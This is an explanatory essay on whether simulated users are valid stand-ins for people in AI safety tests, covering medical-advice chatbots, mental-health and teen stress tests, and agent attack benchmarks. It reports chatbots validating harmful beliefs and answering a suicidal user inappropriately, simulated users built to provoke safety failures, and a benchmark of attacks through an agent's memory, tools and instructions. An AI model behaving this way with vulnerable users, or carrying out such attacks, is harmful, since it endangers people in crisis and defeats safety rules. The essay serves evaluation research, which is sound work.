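A wrong answer about a symptom is more likely to cause harm than a failed shopping task, because someone who misjudges an illness may not get treatment in time. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested how well chatbots help people judge an illness. The researchers ran the test with 1,298 adults in the UK, then repeated it with a language model playing the patient.

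### Ten medical scenarios

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden severe headache, and agreed on the right response to each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. Each participant read one or two scenarios, chose a response and named the conditions behind the choice. Three randomly chosen groups discussed the scenario with GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website.

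| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right response |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the whole scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Control group | More often than people using the models | No significant difference from people using the models |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people using chatbots, so its rate was at most about 48%. Across all four groups, 43.0% of the chosen responses were right. People in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was, which is more dangerous than overestimating it. The study scored answers to written scenarios, so it doesn't measure how many people would have come to harm.

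Bean and colleagues used GPT-4o to play every simulated patient. They gave it the scenario, told it that it had no medical knowledge and instructed it not to invent symptoms. They ran each scenario ten times with each model under test, for 300 conversations. A developer who relied on these simulated patients would have overestimated people's success by at least 26 percentage points for naming a condition and 13 for choosing a response.

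The simulated patients also varied far too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and model, either all ten simulated patients chose the right response or all ten chose a wrong one, so ten runs gave little more information than one. Even so, people did roughly 20 to 33 points better in scenarios that the simulated patient always got right than in those it always got wrong, although the estimates are imprecise. But the simulation did not indicate which scenarios people would find hard when naming conditions.

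### Where people lost the right answer

The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in only 66 to 73% of conversations with people, compared with 91 to 99% of cases when they received the whole scenario. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, and in 16 the person's first message left out some of the necessary information. Seven of those people added symptoms later. Two others described nearly the same headache to GPT-4o, which told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Only the person told to seek emergency care had mentioned that the pain came on suddenly, an important sign of bleeding around the brain.

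The second loss was larger. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, but people named one in their final answers only about half as often. Of the conditions the chatbots suggested, 34.0% were relevant, compared with 38.7% of the conditions that people listed, so people chose hardly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

A simulated patient can avoid much of both losses. Its prompt contains every detail of the scenario, and telling GPT-4o that it has no medical knowledge doesn't remove that knowledge. On its own, GPT-4o named a relevant condition in 94.7% of cases, so the simulated patient could often have recognised the right suggestion or found the answer without the chatbot's help.

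The human participants were also playing patients. They described symptoms they had read about and felt no pain or fear, so real patients may leave out different things. The three models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may ask better questions. Neither limitation explains why the simulation was wrong about these participants, because the simulated patients were given the same scenarios and used the same chatbots.

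### Whether people rely on an answer

The second loss depends partly on how people decide whether to trust an answer. In an earlier experiment, Rel-A.I., 50 people saw the start of an AI agent's answer, worded with more or less certainty, and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up themselves. *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (Wang and Hu, 2026) tests whether language models can reproduce the results in place of people, using the original 90 questions, which cover five subjects. The table compares people with Mistral Small, the closest match among the four larger models in the main test.

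| Wording of the answer | People who relied on it | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | 87% | 43% |
| Moderately certain | 54% | 33% |
| Uncertain | 9% | 11% |

Like people, Mistral Small relied more on confident answers, but the effect was less than half as large. Across the 15 combinations of subject and wording, its reliance rates differed from people's by an average of 22.5 points. Wang and Hu estimate that chance alone would make two groups of 50 people differ by about 2.5 points. If 10% of an agent's confident answers were wrong and users couldn't tell which, people would accept about 87 wrong answers in every 1,000 confident ones and Mistral Small only 43, so the simulation would miss about half of the dangerous cases.

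The models were even less useful for comparing subject areas. People relied slightly more on answers about mathematics than about law. Mistral Small's estimates of such differences were off by 8.3 points on average, compared with 4.6 points if one simply assumed no difference.

Adding personas didn't reliably help. When Wang and Hu gave Phi 3.5 mini, a smaller model, eight personas that varied in habits such as checking answers, its average error in reliance rates fell from 37.8 to 20.0 points, but its error in the differences between subjects rose from 10.3 to 17.2. The comparison rests on one small human study and measured reliance rather than harm. The largest model tested had 72 billion parameters, so today's best models might do better.

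### Building vulnerable users

Researchers simulate users in a suicidal crisis because it would be unethical to expose real people in that state to a chatbot to see whether it makes things worse. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) does this in a test called SIM-VAIL. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulates teenagers. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, October 2026) presents MIRROR-Eval, which includes companion apps.

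| | SIM-VAIL | SAFE-Teen | MIRROR-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated users | 30 profiles: five psychiatric vulnerabilities, each with six aims | Teenagers aged 13 to 17, in 983 variants of 106 scenarios | Six people aged 13 to 68, each at two stages of a suicidal crisis |
| Basis of the profiles | Three psychiatrists' knowledge of these conditions | Clinicians' cases, common patterns and plausible inventions | A study of suicides in Singapore and a list of warning signs |
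| Checks | 27 doctors rated single exchanges | A second clinician reviewed each scenario, and clinicians rated some conversations | Mental health practitioners reviewed the profiles |
| Model playing the user | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.6 Terra | Gemma 3 27B |
| Size | 810 conversations, 9 chatbots | 32,555 conversations, 18 chatbots | 960 conversations, 8 chatbot set-ups |

SIM-VAIL simulates users with depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) or insecure attachment, which involves a strong fear of abandonment. A user may want the chatbot to confirm a distorted belief, approve a risky action, reassure them, let them depend on it, play down symptoms or glorify distress. The prompt tells the model playing the user to stay in character and steer the chatbot towards a safety failure without asking directly for dangerous instructions. The conversation stops when this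 model judges that the chatbot has failed, or after ten exchanges. Another language model then scores how concerning the chatbot's behaviour was, from 1 to 10.

SAFE-Teen isolates the effect of a single reply by the simulated teenager. When the chatbot offers help, asks about something the teenager hasn't shared or refuses a request, the program copies the conversation and continues each copy with a different reply. For example, the teenager may accept help in one copy and decline it in another. When the copies differ in how much the teenager reveals, a second model checks that the reply did what the test required, and the simulator can try again up to three times.

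The checks in all three tests show that the simulated users are plausible, but don't show whether they are typical. The doctors in SIM-VAIL judged that 44% of the user's messages read as genuine and another 36% were broadly plausible. None of the 27 doctors reported being a psychiatrist, though 17 gave no speciality. In SAFE-Teen, clinicians called the chosen simulator "very realistic" in 7 of 12 assessments and "mostly realistic" in the other 5, but no teenagers checked the messages. Simulated users who each sound real can still be too similar to one another, as happens in persona collapse.

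### How much the profile changes the result

Judging by the published statistics for SIM-VAIL, differences between the 30 user profiles explained about 10% more of the variation in scores than differences between the nine chatbots did. Simulated users with psychosis or mania drew the most concerning behaviour from the chatbots, and those with OCD drew the least. Nearly 40% of the variation between profiles came from particular combinations of vulnerability and aim. For example, users with OCD received more concerning replies when they wanted to depend on the chatbot or plan something risky. A tester who gave each vulnerability only one aim could easily have missed this.

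In SAFE-Teen, the simulated teenager's response to an offer or a refusal affected the failure rate more than how much the teenager revealed. Pushing back on a refusal raised the failure rate by about 12 points for both diagnosing mental illness and helping with substance misuse. Turning down outside help raised the failure rate for emotional dependence by 17.6 points. A simulated teenager who always accepted the chatbot's first answer would have made the chatbots look safer.

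Liao and colleagues counted red flags in replies, such as validating a harmful belief or taking the place of professional care. One reply can have several. The table gives the average number of red flags per 20-turn conversation, first for users who had thoughts of suicide and then for users who had a plan.

| Simulated user | Companion apps, thoughts | Companion apps, plan | General chatbots, thoughts | General chatbots, plan |
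|---|---|---|---|---|
| Girl, 13 | 9.5 | 16.0 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| Boy, 17 | 11.6 | 18.3 | 3.0 | 5.1 |
| Man, 19 | 9.5 | 25.2 | 2.8 | 5.9 |
| Woman, 26 | 14.2 | 8.9 | 5.6 | 4.2 |
| Man, 42 | 9.5 | 17.4 | 4.5 | 3.9 |
| Widow, 68 | 11.2 | 29.2 | 6.8 | 7.7 |

Once the user had a plan, the number of red flags rose sharply for five of the six simulated users. A tester who simulated only the sixth, the 26-year-old woman, would have concluded that companion apps become safer at that point. The table doesn't show that these apps treat older women worse than younger ones, because each row is one invented person with their own history and way of writing. Liao and colleagues also warn that the model counting the flags may react more strongly when the user mentions a plan.

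### Ethics and calibration

The case for these tests is strong because they show how chatbots actually reply, even though the users are simulated. In one MIRROR-Eval conversation, the simulated widow said that she was about to end her life, and Replika, a companion app, replied as if wishing her a good night's sleep. Its developer can tell that this needs fixing without data on real widows. As Weilnhammer and colleagues argue, simulation also lets researchers investigate questions that would be unethical or impractical to study with real users.

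The main objection is that nobody has matched the profiles to real patients. Weilnhammer and colleagues say that their users are "not empirically calibrated digital twins of real patients". They designed these users to put chatbots under pressure, so the 30 profiles are not a representative sample.

Researchers can compare the profiles with existing data, even though it would be unethical to expose people to a dangerous chatbot. *The Average Patient* (2026) compares simulated psychiatric patients' answers to each questionnaire item with those of real respondents who had the same total score. The simulated answers differed from the real ones in a way that the distribution of total scores didn't show. A profile can therefore have a realistic severity of illness but an unrealistic pattern of symptoms.

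Suitable conversations are harder to obtain than questionnaires. *PSI-Bench* (2026) compares simulated and human conversations about depression, but its human conversations are crowd-sourced and acted, because privacy and ethics restrict access to clinical records. Even real therapy records would only show how patients talk to a therapist, and patients may talk differently to a chatbot.

### A failure is not a failure rate

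A failure in one of these tests shows that the chatbot can fail that way when someone writes such messages. As with any stress population, it doesn't show how often this will happen, because none of the three tests estimates how many real users resemble each profile.

Weilnhammer and colleagues call their findings a "risk floor". This is reasonable if it means that other users would probably reveal more kinds of failure. But the findings don't establish a minimum failure rate, because the simulated users were trying to provoke failures and most real users aren't.

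SAFE-Teen's headline failure rates overstate how often a chatbot fails in a single conversation. Mock and colleagues count a safety criterion as failed in a scenario if the chatbot fails it in any of the scenario's variants, of which there are about nine. A chatbot with an independent 5% chance of failing in each of nine variants would fail at least one of them 37% of the time. Counted this way, the failure rate across the 18 chatbots was 43.3% with no added instructions and 24.9% with a system prompt that gave the user's age range and explained how to protect teenagers. In the matched conversations where the teenager accepted or declined help, the failure rates without the prompt were 19.9% and 23.7%, respectively.

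The fall from 43.3% to 24.9% is more informative than either figure alone, because the scenarios and the simulator were the same in both conditions. It is good evidence that the prompt helps, though perhaps not by the same amount with real teenagers. Even with the prompt, chatbots failed to respond properly to indirect signs of suicide risk in 52% of the relevant cases.

Comparisons between chatbots depend on the mix of users. In SIM-VAIL, two Grok models behaved much like the other chatbots with users who had OCD but far worse with users who had mania.

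### Replacing the model that plays the user

Changing the models that run a test can change its results. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best score in SIM-VAIL, 1.02, when Claude models played the user and did the scoring. Its score worsened to 1.90 when GPT-5 took over both roles. Weilnhammer and colleagues conclude that Sonnet's lead didn't come from being tested by related models, since the next-best chatbot had scored 3.02. But that score came from the original test, and the other chatbots' scores might also have worsened with GPT-5. Because both roles changed at once, the comparison can't show whether GPT-5 was a more difficult user or a stricter judge.

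*Risky-Bench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents that order food, book services and arrange travel, and measured how often an attack made the agent break a safety rule. The attack could come through the user's requests, the agent's surroundings, its memory, its tools or its own instructions. GPT-4.1 normally played the user, but the researchers repeated the food-delivery tests with Claude Opus 4.6 in that role and changed nothing else.

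The paper reports only minor fluctuations, and the average attack success rate was stable, at about 45% with GPT-4.1 as the user and 44% with Claude. The agent based on GPT-4.1 went from fourth most vulnerable to second, as its overall rate rose from 48.8% to 54.4%, although the paper reports no change in the agents' overall ranking.

Individual results changed more. The largest change was for Qwen-Plus, whose rate fell from 66% to 41% in tests where the attack came through the agent's own instructions. The next largest was for the GPT-4.1 agent, whose rate rose from 22% to 38% in tests where the harmful request came from the user. Each of these figures comes from only 50 tasks. If the runs were independent, at least one of the 35 results would change as much as Qwen-Plus's by chance about 30% of the time. The tests are therefore too small to show which agents are sensitive to the choice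 of user.

Some stability is also unsurprising because most of the attacks didn't come mainly from the user. Both simulated users were chat models trained to be helpful, so their similar averages are weak evidence about real customers.

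## Checking simulated people against real ones

Two simulated users can agree with each other and both differ from real people, so a tester needs data on real people to check them. The table lists five things to compare, from the weakest evidence to the strongest.

| What to compare | Merging | Asking for a refund |
|---|---|---|
| Single actions | Does the simulated driver brake when the recorded one did? | Does the next message resemble the real customer's? |
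| The population | Do as many drivers close the gap, and do their gaps vary as much? | Are as many customers curt, careless or confused? |
| The individual | Does a driver who closes the gap once tend to do it again? | Does a customer who wants an exchange still want one at the end? |
| Reaction to a changed agent | If the agent signals earlier, do drivers make room as people would? | If the agent stops asking for confirmation, do customers notice as often as people would? |
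| The agent's results | Is the crash rate the same, and does the same agent come out safest? | Is the rate of wrong cancellations the same, and the ranking of agents? |

Most existing checks cover only part of how well simulated people match real ones. The Waymo realism score covers single actions and some of the population's variety, and the outcome calibration error covers the agent's success rate. A simulation that matches crash records reproduces how often people hit each other, but it may still be wrong about how often they would hit the agent.

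A simulator can pass one check and fail the next. Suppose 70% of drivers slow down for a merging car and 30% close the gap. A simulator in which everyone slows down predicts the individual driver correctly 70% of the time. A simulator that draws drivers at random in the right proportions is correct only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. The first simulator is better at predicting single actions, even though it leaves out the drivers who make the merge dangerous.

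A simulated population can also be realistic overall when its individual members differ from the real people they represent. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* describes a real user who wanted a YouTube channel about alternate history. The simulated user chose internet mysteries instead, then asked for a name, logo and banner to match. This change would hardly affect population averages, because the simulated user still made ordinary requests in an ordinary order.

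A simulated person who stays consistent may still react wrongly. If a customer complained because the original agent was slow, a simulator may turn her into someone who always complains, even to a fast agent. A simulated reaction can also have the right direction and size but start from the wrong level. Suppose showing the order number makes customers object to mistakes 20 percentage points more often, both in simulation and in reality. If the simulated rate rises from 60% to 80% and the real rate from 20% to 40%, real customers still fail to object to three times as many mistakes as simulated ones.

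The strongest check compares an agent's results with simulated people to its results with real people, because the safety claim is about those results. But the results may match only because errors in the simulation cancel out, and a match is evidence only about the agents that were compared. The ranking of agents and their failure rates also need separate checks, since a simulation that halves every agent's failure rate ranks them correctly but makes them all look too safe.

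### Spoiling simulators on purpose

A score for simulated users is useful only if it falls when they get worse. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* tested this by spoiling a simulator in ten known ways. It took real sessions in which people worked with an agent on things like apps and documents, and replayed each one with an ordinary simulated user and again with a spoiled one, using the same opening request and the same agent.

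They then applied scoring methods adapted from four earlier studies: SimulatorArena, VISTA, SWE-Together and Sim2Real (the behavioural part of the User-Sim Index). A method counted as catching a fault if at least one of its scores was reliably lower for the spoiled replays.

| What the spoiled user did | Earlier methods that caught it |
|---|---|
| Excused the mistakes of one favoured agent | None |
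| Stayed dissatisfied because the original agent had been bad | SimulatorArena, VISTA, SWE-Together |
| Approved broken work | SimulatorArena |
| Stopped early | SWE-Together |
| Stated every requirement at the start | SimulatorArena, VISTA, SWE-Together |
| Pursued a different goal | VISTA |
| Forgot the requirements | SWE-Together |
| Wrote in a different style | SimulatorArena, SWE-Together |
| Switched language | SimulatorArena, VISTA |
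| Debugged the agent's code | SimulatorArena, VISTA, SWE-Together |

SimulatorArena caught six faults, VISTA five, SWE-Together six and Sim2Real none. They missed different faults, so a tester who used all four would have caught nine. The only fault that all four missed was favouritism, which is serious in a comparison of agents because it makes one agent look better than its work justifies.

Sim2Real's result of zero is partly due to the test. Its index describes a whole population, so the researchers could apply it only to groups of 100 sessions. For a fault to count as detected, the score had to drop in at least 97.5% of repeated draws, and it dropped in 91% when the simulated users changed their writing style. The other methods could also compare individual replays, with about 500 pairs for many of the faults, which makes small differences much easier to detect.

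The fault that matters most for safety is approving broken work, because a user who does so removes a check on the agent. Yet groups of such users scored higher than ordinary simulated users on each of VISTA's three measures in at least 99% of draws. The study didn't count harms, but a developer who chose simulated users by these scores could end up with the ones who let the most mistakes through.

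Reading the conversations is not a reliable check. Two people looked at pairs of replays and tried to pick the spoiled one. They were right 56% of the time, counting "unsure" as half right, and only 68% of the time even when the spoiled replay had switched language.

### Three levels, and no overall winner

The researchers built their own suite to fill these gaps. It has three levels:

- **Ranking:** a language model labels each of the user's reactions. An agent gains a point when the user accepts its work or ends the session, and loses one when the user corrects or rejects it. The suite compares the resulting ranking of agents with one based on real users.
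- **Population:** this level compares the mix of things users do, the length and style of their messages, how much more often they complain after an error, and how much of the information comes from them.
- **Individual:** a language model checks whether each simulated user keeps the real user's goal, requirements, writing style and standards.

This suite caught all ten faults, but the researchers designed it in response to what the other methods had missed. A fairer test would use faults that somebody else invented after the suite was finished.

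A suite can also catch a fault by only a small margin. The suite caught early stopping through its check on requirements, which ranked the ordinary replay higher in only 56% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. The suite's population score rose by about 8 points, because the ordinary simulated users talked for longer than real people and cutting them off made their session lengths more realistic. When half of a population approved broken work, its mix of actions usually matched real users' better than the unaltered population's did. This is probably because the ordinary simulated users complained too much, so adding some who never complained corrected the average.

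The researchers then used the suite to compare six simulators on 351 real sessions by 348 people, in 23 languages. Three of the simulators gave a language model a profile of the real user, extracted from that user's session.

| Simulator | Ranking | Population | Individual | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile, played by Sonnet 5 | 47 | 87 | 83 | 70 |
| SimulatorArena | 57 | 79 | 74 | 69 |
| Profile, played by Terra | 42 | 73 | 84 | 64 |
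| Profile, played by Luna | 40 | 72 | 78 | 61 |
| Tau²-bench | 33 | 82 | 74 | 59 |
| MIMESIS-9B | 27 | 82 | 61 | 51 |

No simulator led at every level, because the levels measure different things. Simulated users can rank agents correctly while sounding nothing like the people they represent, as long as they are more satisfied with better work. A profile helps a simulated user keep the right goal and style but doesn't make it a good judge of the work. For example, one simulated user called two agents' results "perfect", although one agent delivered the logo and banner the user had asked for and the other delivered only instructions for making them elsewhere.

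SimulatorArena's lead over the Sonnet 5 simulator in ranking agents is less secure than the scores suggest. Nine agents make 36 pairs, and the reported correlations imply that SimulatorArena's simulator put 30 of them in the same order as real users did, compared with 26 for the Sonnet 5 simulator. A difference of four pairs could easily be luck. The ranking also measures satisfaction rather than safety, and it is a crude measure because a user who gives up dissatisfied adds the same point to the agent's score as one who leaves happy.

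The profile-based simulators had an advantage at the individual level. The suite scored them on the same sessions their profiles came from, so the simulated users knew in advance what the real users would ask for. In one case, the profile listed two pieces of speech software as the user's own requirements, although the original agent had picked them.

### The reply nobody gave

It is hardest to check how a person would have responded to an agent she never used, because her recorded messages fit only the original agent's behavior. For example, a programmer's complaint that her coding agent committed a change too early makes no sense if the new agent waits to commit.

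Kim, Wu and Kim (2026), in *SWE-WhatIf*, try to solve this problem by recovering the reasons for the users' replies. From each recorded session, language models extract what the user wanted, what would satisfy her, and what led her to raise or drop each request. After each of the new agent's turns, the simulator checks which of these conditions now hold and bases the next message on them. For example, the simulated programmer objects to an early commit only if the new agent actually commits early.

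The researchers ran three tests on 89 real coding sessions:

- **Replication:** given the recorded conversation so far, does the simulator reply as the real user did?
- **Robustness:** does it still do so after a language model has paraphrased the conversation and merged some of the messages?
- **Adaptation:** does it respond suitably to an agent that behaves differently?

To test adaptation, they used what the user disliked, which is the only thing a recording reveals about other agents. They told one agent to repeat the actions the user had objected to, and another to avoid them. If the simulated user is faithful, the agent that avoids them should score higher. Each agent's score was the share of the user's goals it met, multiplied by (real messages + 1)/(simulated messages + 1). An agent that met 80% of the goals would score 1.2 if the simulated user sent three messages where the real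 one had sent five, but 0.6 if the simulated user sent seven.

| Simulator | Replication | Robustness | Adaptation: wins for the better-behaved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in the prompt | 25.6 | 25.2 | 55.1% |
| SWE-Interact | 33.2 | 33.1 | 50.6% |
| SWE-Together | 45.9 | 44.7 | 55.6% |
| SWE-WhatIf | 49.1 | 45.1 | 66.3% |

SWE-Together, which chooses from a script of the user's recorded messages, came close to SWE-WhatIf on replication and closer still on robustness. But with SWE-Together, the better-behaved agent won little more often than chance. When the agent departed from the recorded session, no scripted message fitted, and in 96% of replays the simulated user let the agent carry on at least once where the real user had stepped in. These results are good evidence that a simulator can predict recorded replies well and still fail to produce suitable new ones. The evidence that SWE-WhatIf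 adapts better than SWE-Together is weaker, because the 11-point difference over 89 tasks could be chance.

The adaptation test is also incomplete because it shows whether a simulated user stops objecting when the cause disappears, but not whether she objects to something new. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated user ignores anything the recorded user never reacted to. If the original agent never deleted a file, the session contains no evidence of how its user would respond to an agent that does. To detect harm, a safety tester should therefore check what the agent did to the files or the database rather than rely on the simulated user to complain.

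One way to check a simulated person is to ask the real one. Sixteen programmers read replays of their own sessions that used new agents, and marked 49% of the simulated replies as sounding like them, 38% as partly like them and 13% as not like them. But people may be poor judges of what they would have said. A stronger test would randomly assign each person to one of two agents, build the simulator only from conversations with the first agent, and predict how people behave with the second. This would show whether people as a group react as predicted, though not what any one person would have said to the other agent.

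### The right difference at the wrong level

Testers who give simulated people traits such as low trust can check whether those traits have the same effect as in real people. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Visual Gym*, did this in a simulated kitchen where an AI assistant watches someone cook and gives advice. They compared 45 people with simulated cooks who varied in skill, trust in AI, speed and tolerance of interruptions. For each trait, they calculated how much behaviour changed between two groups of people (x) and between the matching simulated groups (y):

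similarity = 1 − |x − y| / (|x| + |y|)

| Comparison | People | Simulated cooks | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages asking for guidance: wants step-by-step help → wants few interruptions | 47.9% → 20.8% | 44.1% → 17.9% | 0.98 |
| Suggestions followed: high → low trust | 32.3% → 24.3% | 32.9% → 20.1% | 0.77 |
| Efficiency: cautious → faster | 73.7% → 76.0% | 9.9% → 11.5% | 0.82 |
| Tasks completed: less → more skilled | 50.0% → 79.3% | 25.0% → 100% | 0.56 |

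Similarity scores can be misleading. In the efficiency row, the score is 0.82 because both groups gained about two points, but the real cooks were about seven times as efficient as the simulated ones. The real cooks also replied to only 2% of the assistant's messages within ten time steps, while the simulated cooks replied to 79%. An assistant that warns of a fire and waits for an answer would seem to work well in this simulation but might get no answer from a real cook. The study measured task success and quality of help, not injuries.

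Some of the similarities are also weaker evidence than they seem. A language model sorted people into high and low trust by reading their conversations, so people who argued with the assistant were likely to be put in the low-trust group. The skill comparison contrasts people's first game with their last, while the simulated novices and experts differed only in their instructions.

The human players also made mistakes that the simulator couldn't produce. In 55 games without an assistant, a language model identified 163 errors and inefficiencies, 51 of which were not on the simulator's list. Most of the 51 were trouble with the controls, which wouldn't happen in a real kitchen, but in nine cases someone put food on a cooker and forgot to turn it on.

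### A working procedure

Before building the simulator, the developer should set aside some people and some tasks for testing. If a customer's earlier conversations were used to build the simulator, a good match with her later ones may only show that it has memorised her. To support a claim about the public, the developer needs to test the simulator on new people doing new tasks.

The next step is a smaller human study with the same agent, tools and tasks as the simulation. It should cover each relevant group and several levels of difficulty. Each person should do more than one task, so that the developer can tell lasting habits from temporary moods.

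The comparison should include spread as well as averages, for example how much customers vary in the number of messages they send before giving up. Comparing two halves of the human sample shows how large a difference chance alone can produce. The developer can also test the checks by deliberately making the simulator worse, for instance by making some customers approve everything, and seeing whether any score falls.

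The human sample can then correct the simulated estimate. For each group:

corrected rate = simulated rate on all tasks + (human rate − simulated rate) on the tasks people did

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer simulates many thousands of refund conversations, then recruits 200 people from each of three groups to do a sample of the tasks once each. The rates are the share of conversations in which the agent changes the wrong order.

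| Group | Share of users | Simulated, all tasks | Simulated, sampled tasks | People, sampled tasks | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 80% | 1% | 1.5% | 2% | 1.5% |
| Impatient | 15% | 3% | 4% | 6% | 5% |
| Confused | 5% | 8% | 10% | 20% | 18% |
| All, weighted | 100% | 1.65% | 2.3% | 3.5% | 2.85% |

The simulation alone gives 1.65%, which is too low because real customers fared worse than simulated ones on the same tasks. The human study alone gives 3.5%, which is too high because its tasks happened to be harder than average. Adding the 1.2-point gap between real and simulated customers to the simulated rate gives a corrected rate of 2.85%.

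With 600 people, this total has a standard error of about 0.84 points, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 1.2% to 4.5%, which includes the original 1.65%. For confused customers, the interval is about 12% to 24%, well above the simulated 8%. The developer therefore has good evidence that the agent changes the wrong order for confused customers more often than it did in simulation, but not yet that the overall rate is higher. Nearly 90% of the variance in the total comes from the cooperative group, where only four people had the wrong order changed, so recruiting more cooperative customers would narrow the overall interval most.

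The correction assumes that the gap is the same, on average, for the tasks people did and the tasks they didn't. This is reasonable if the developer chose people's tasks at random. If the developer chose them by difficulty, each difficulty level needs its own correction, as the tau-bench results suggest. The simulated runs also have to fail on roughly the same tasks as the human ones. If they don't, subtracting them mostly adds noise, and a human study on randomly chosen tasks would give a better estimate by itself.

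Finally, the developer should state which claims are based on simulation alone. In this example, the human study supports the rates for three groups with one version of the agent. No human data supports an estimate for customers who write in another language, or for a rare type that no participant resembled. A claim that next month's version is safer also lacks human data, since people may react to it in ways that the old correction doesn't cover.
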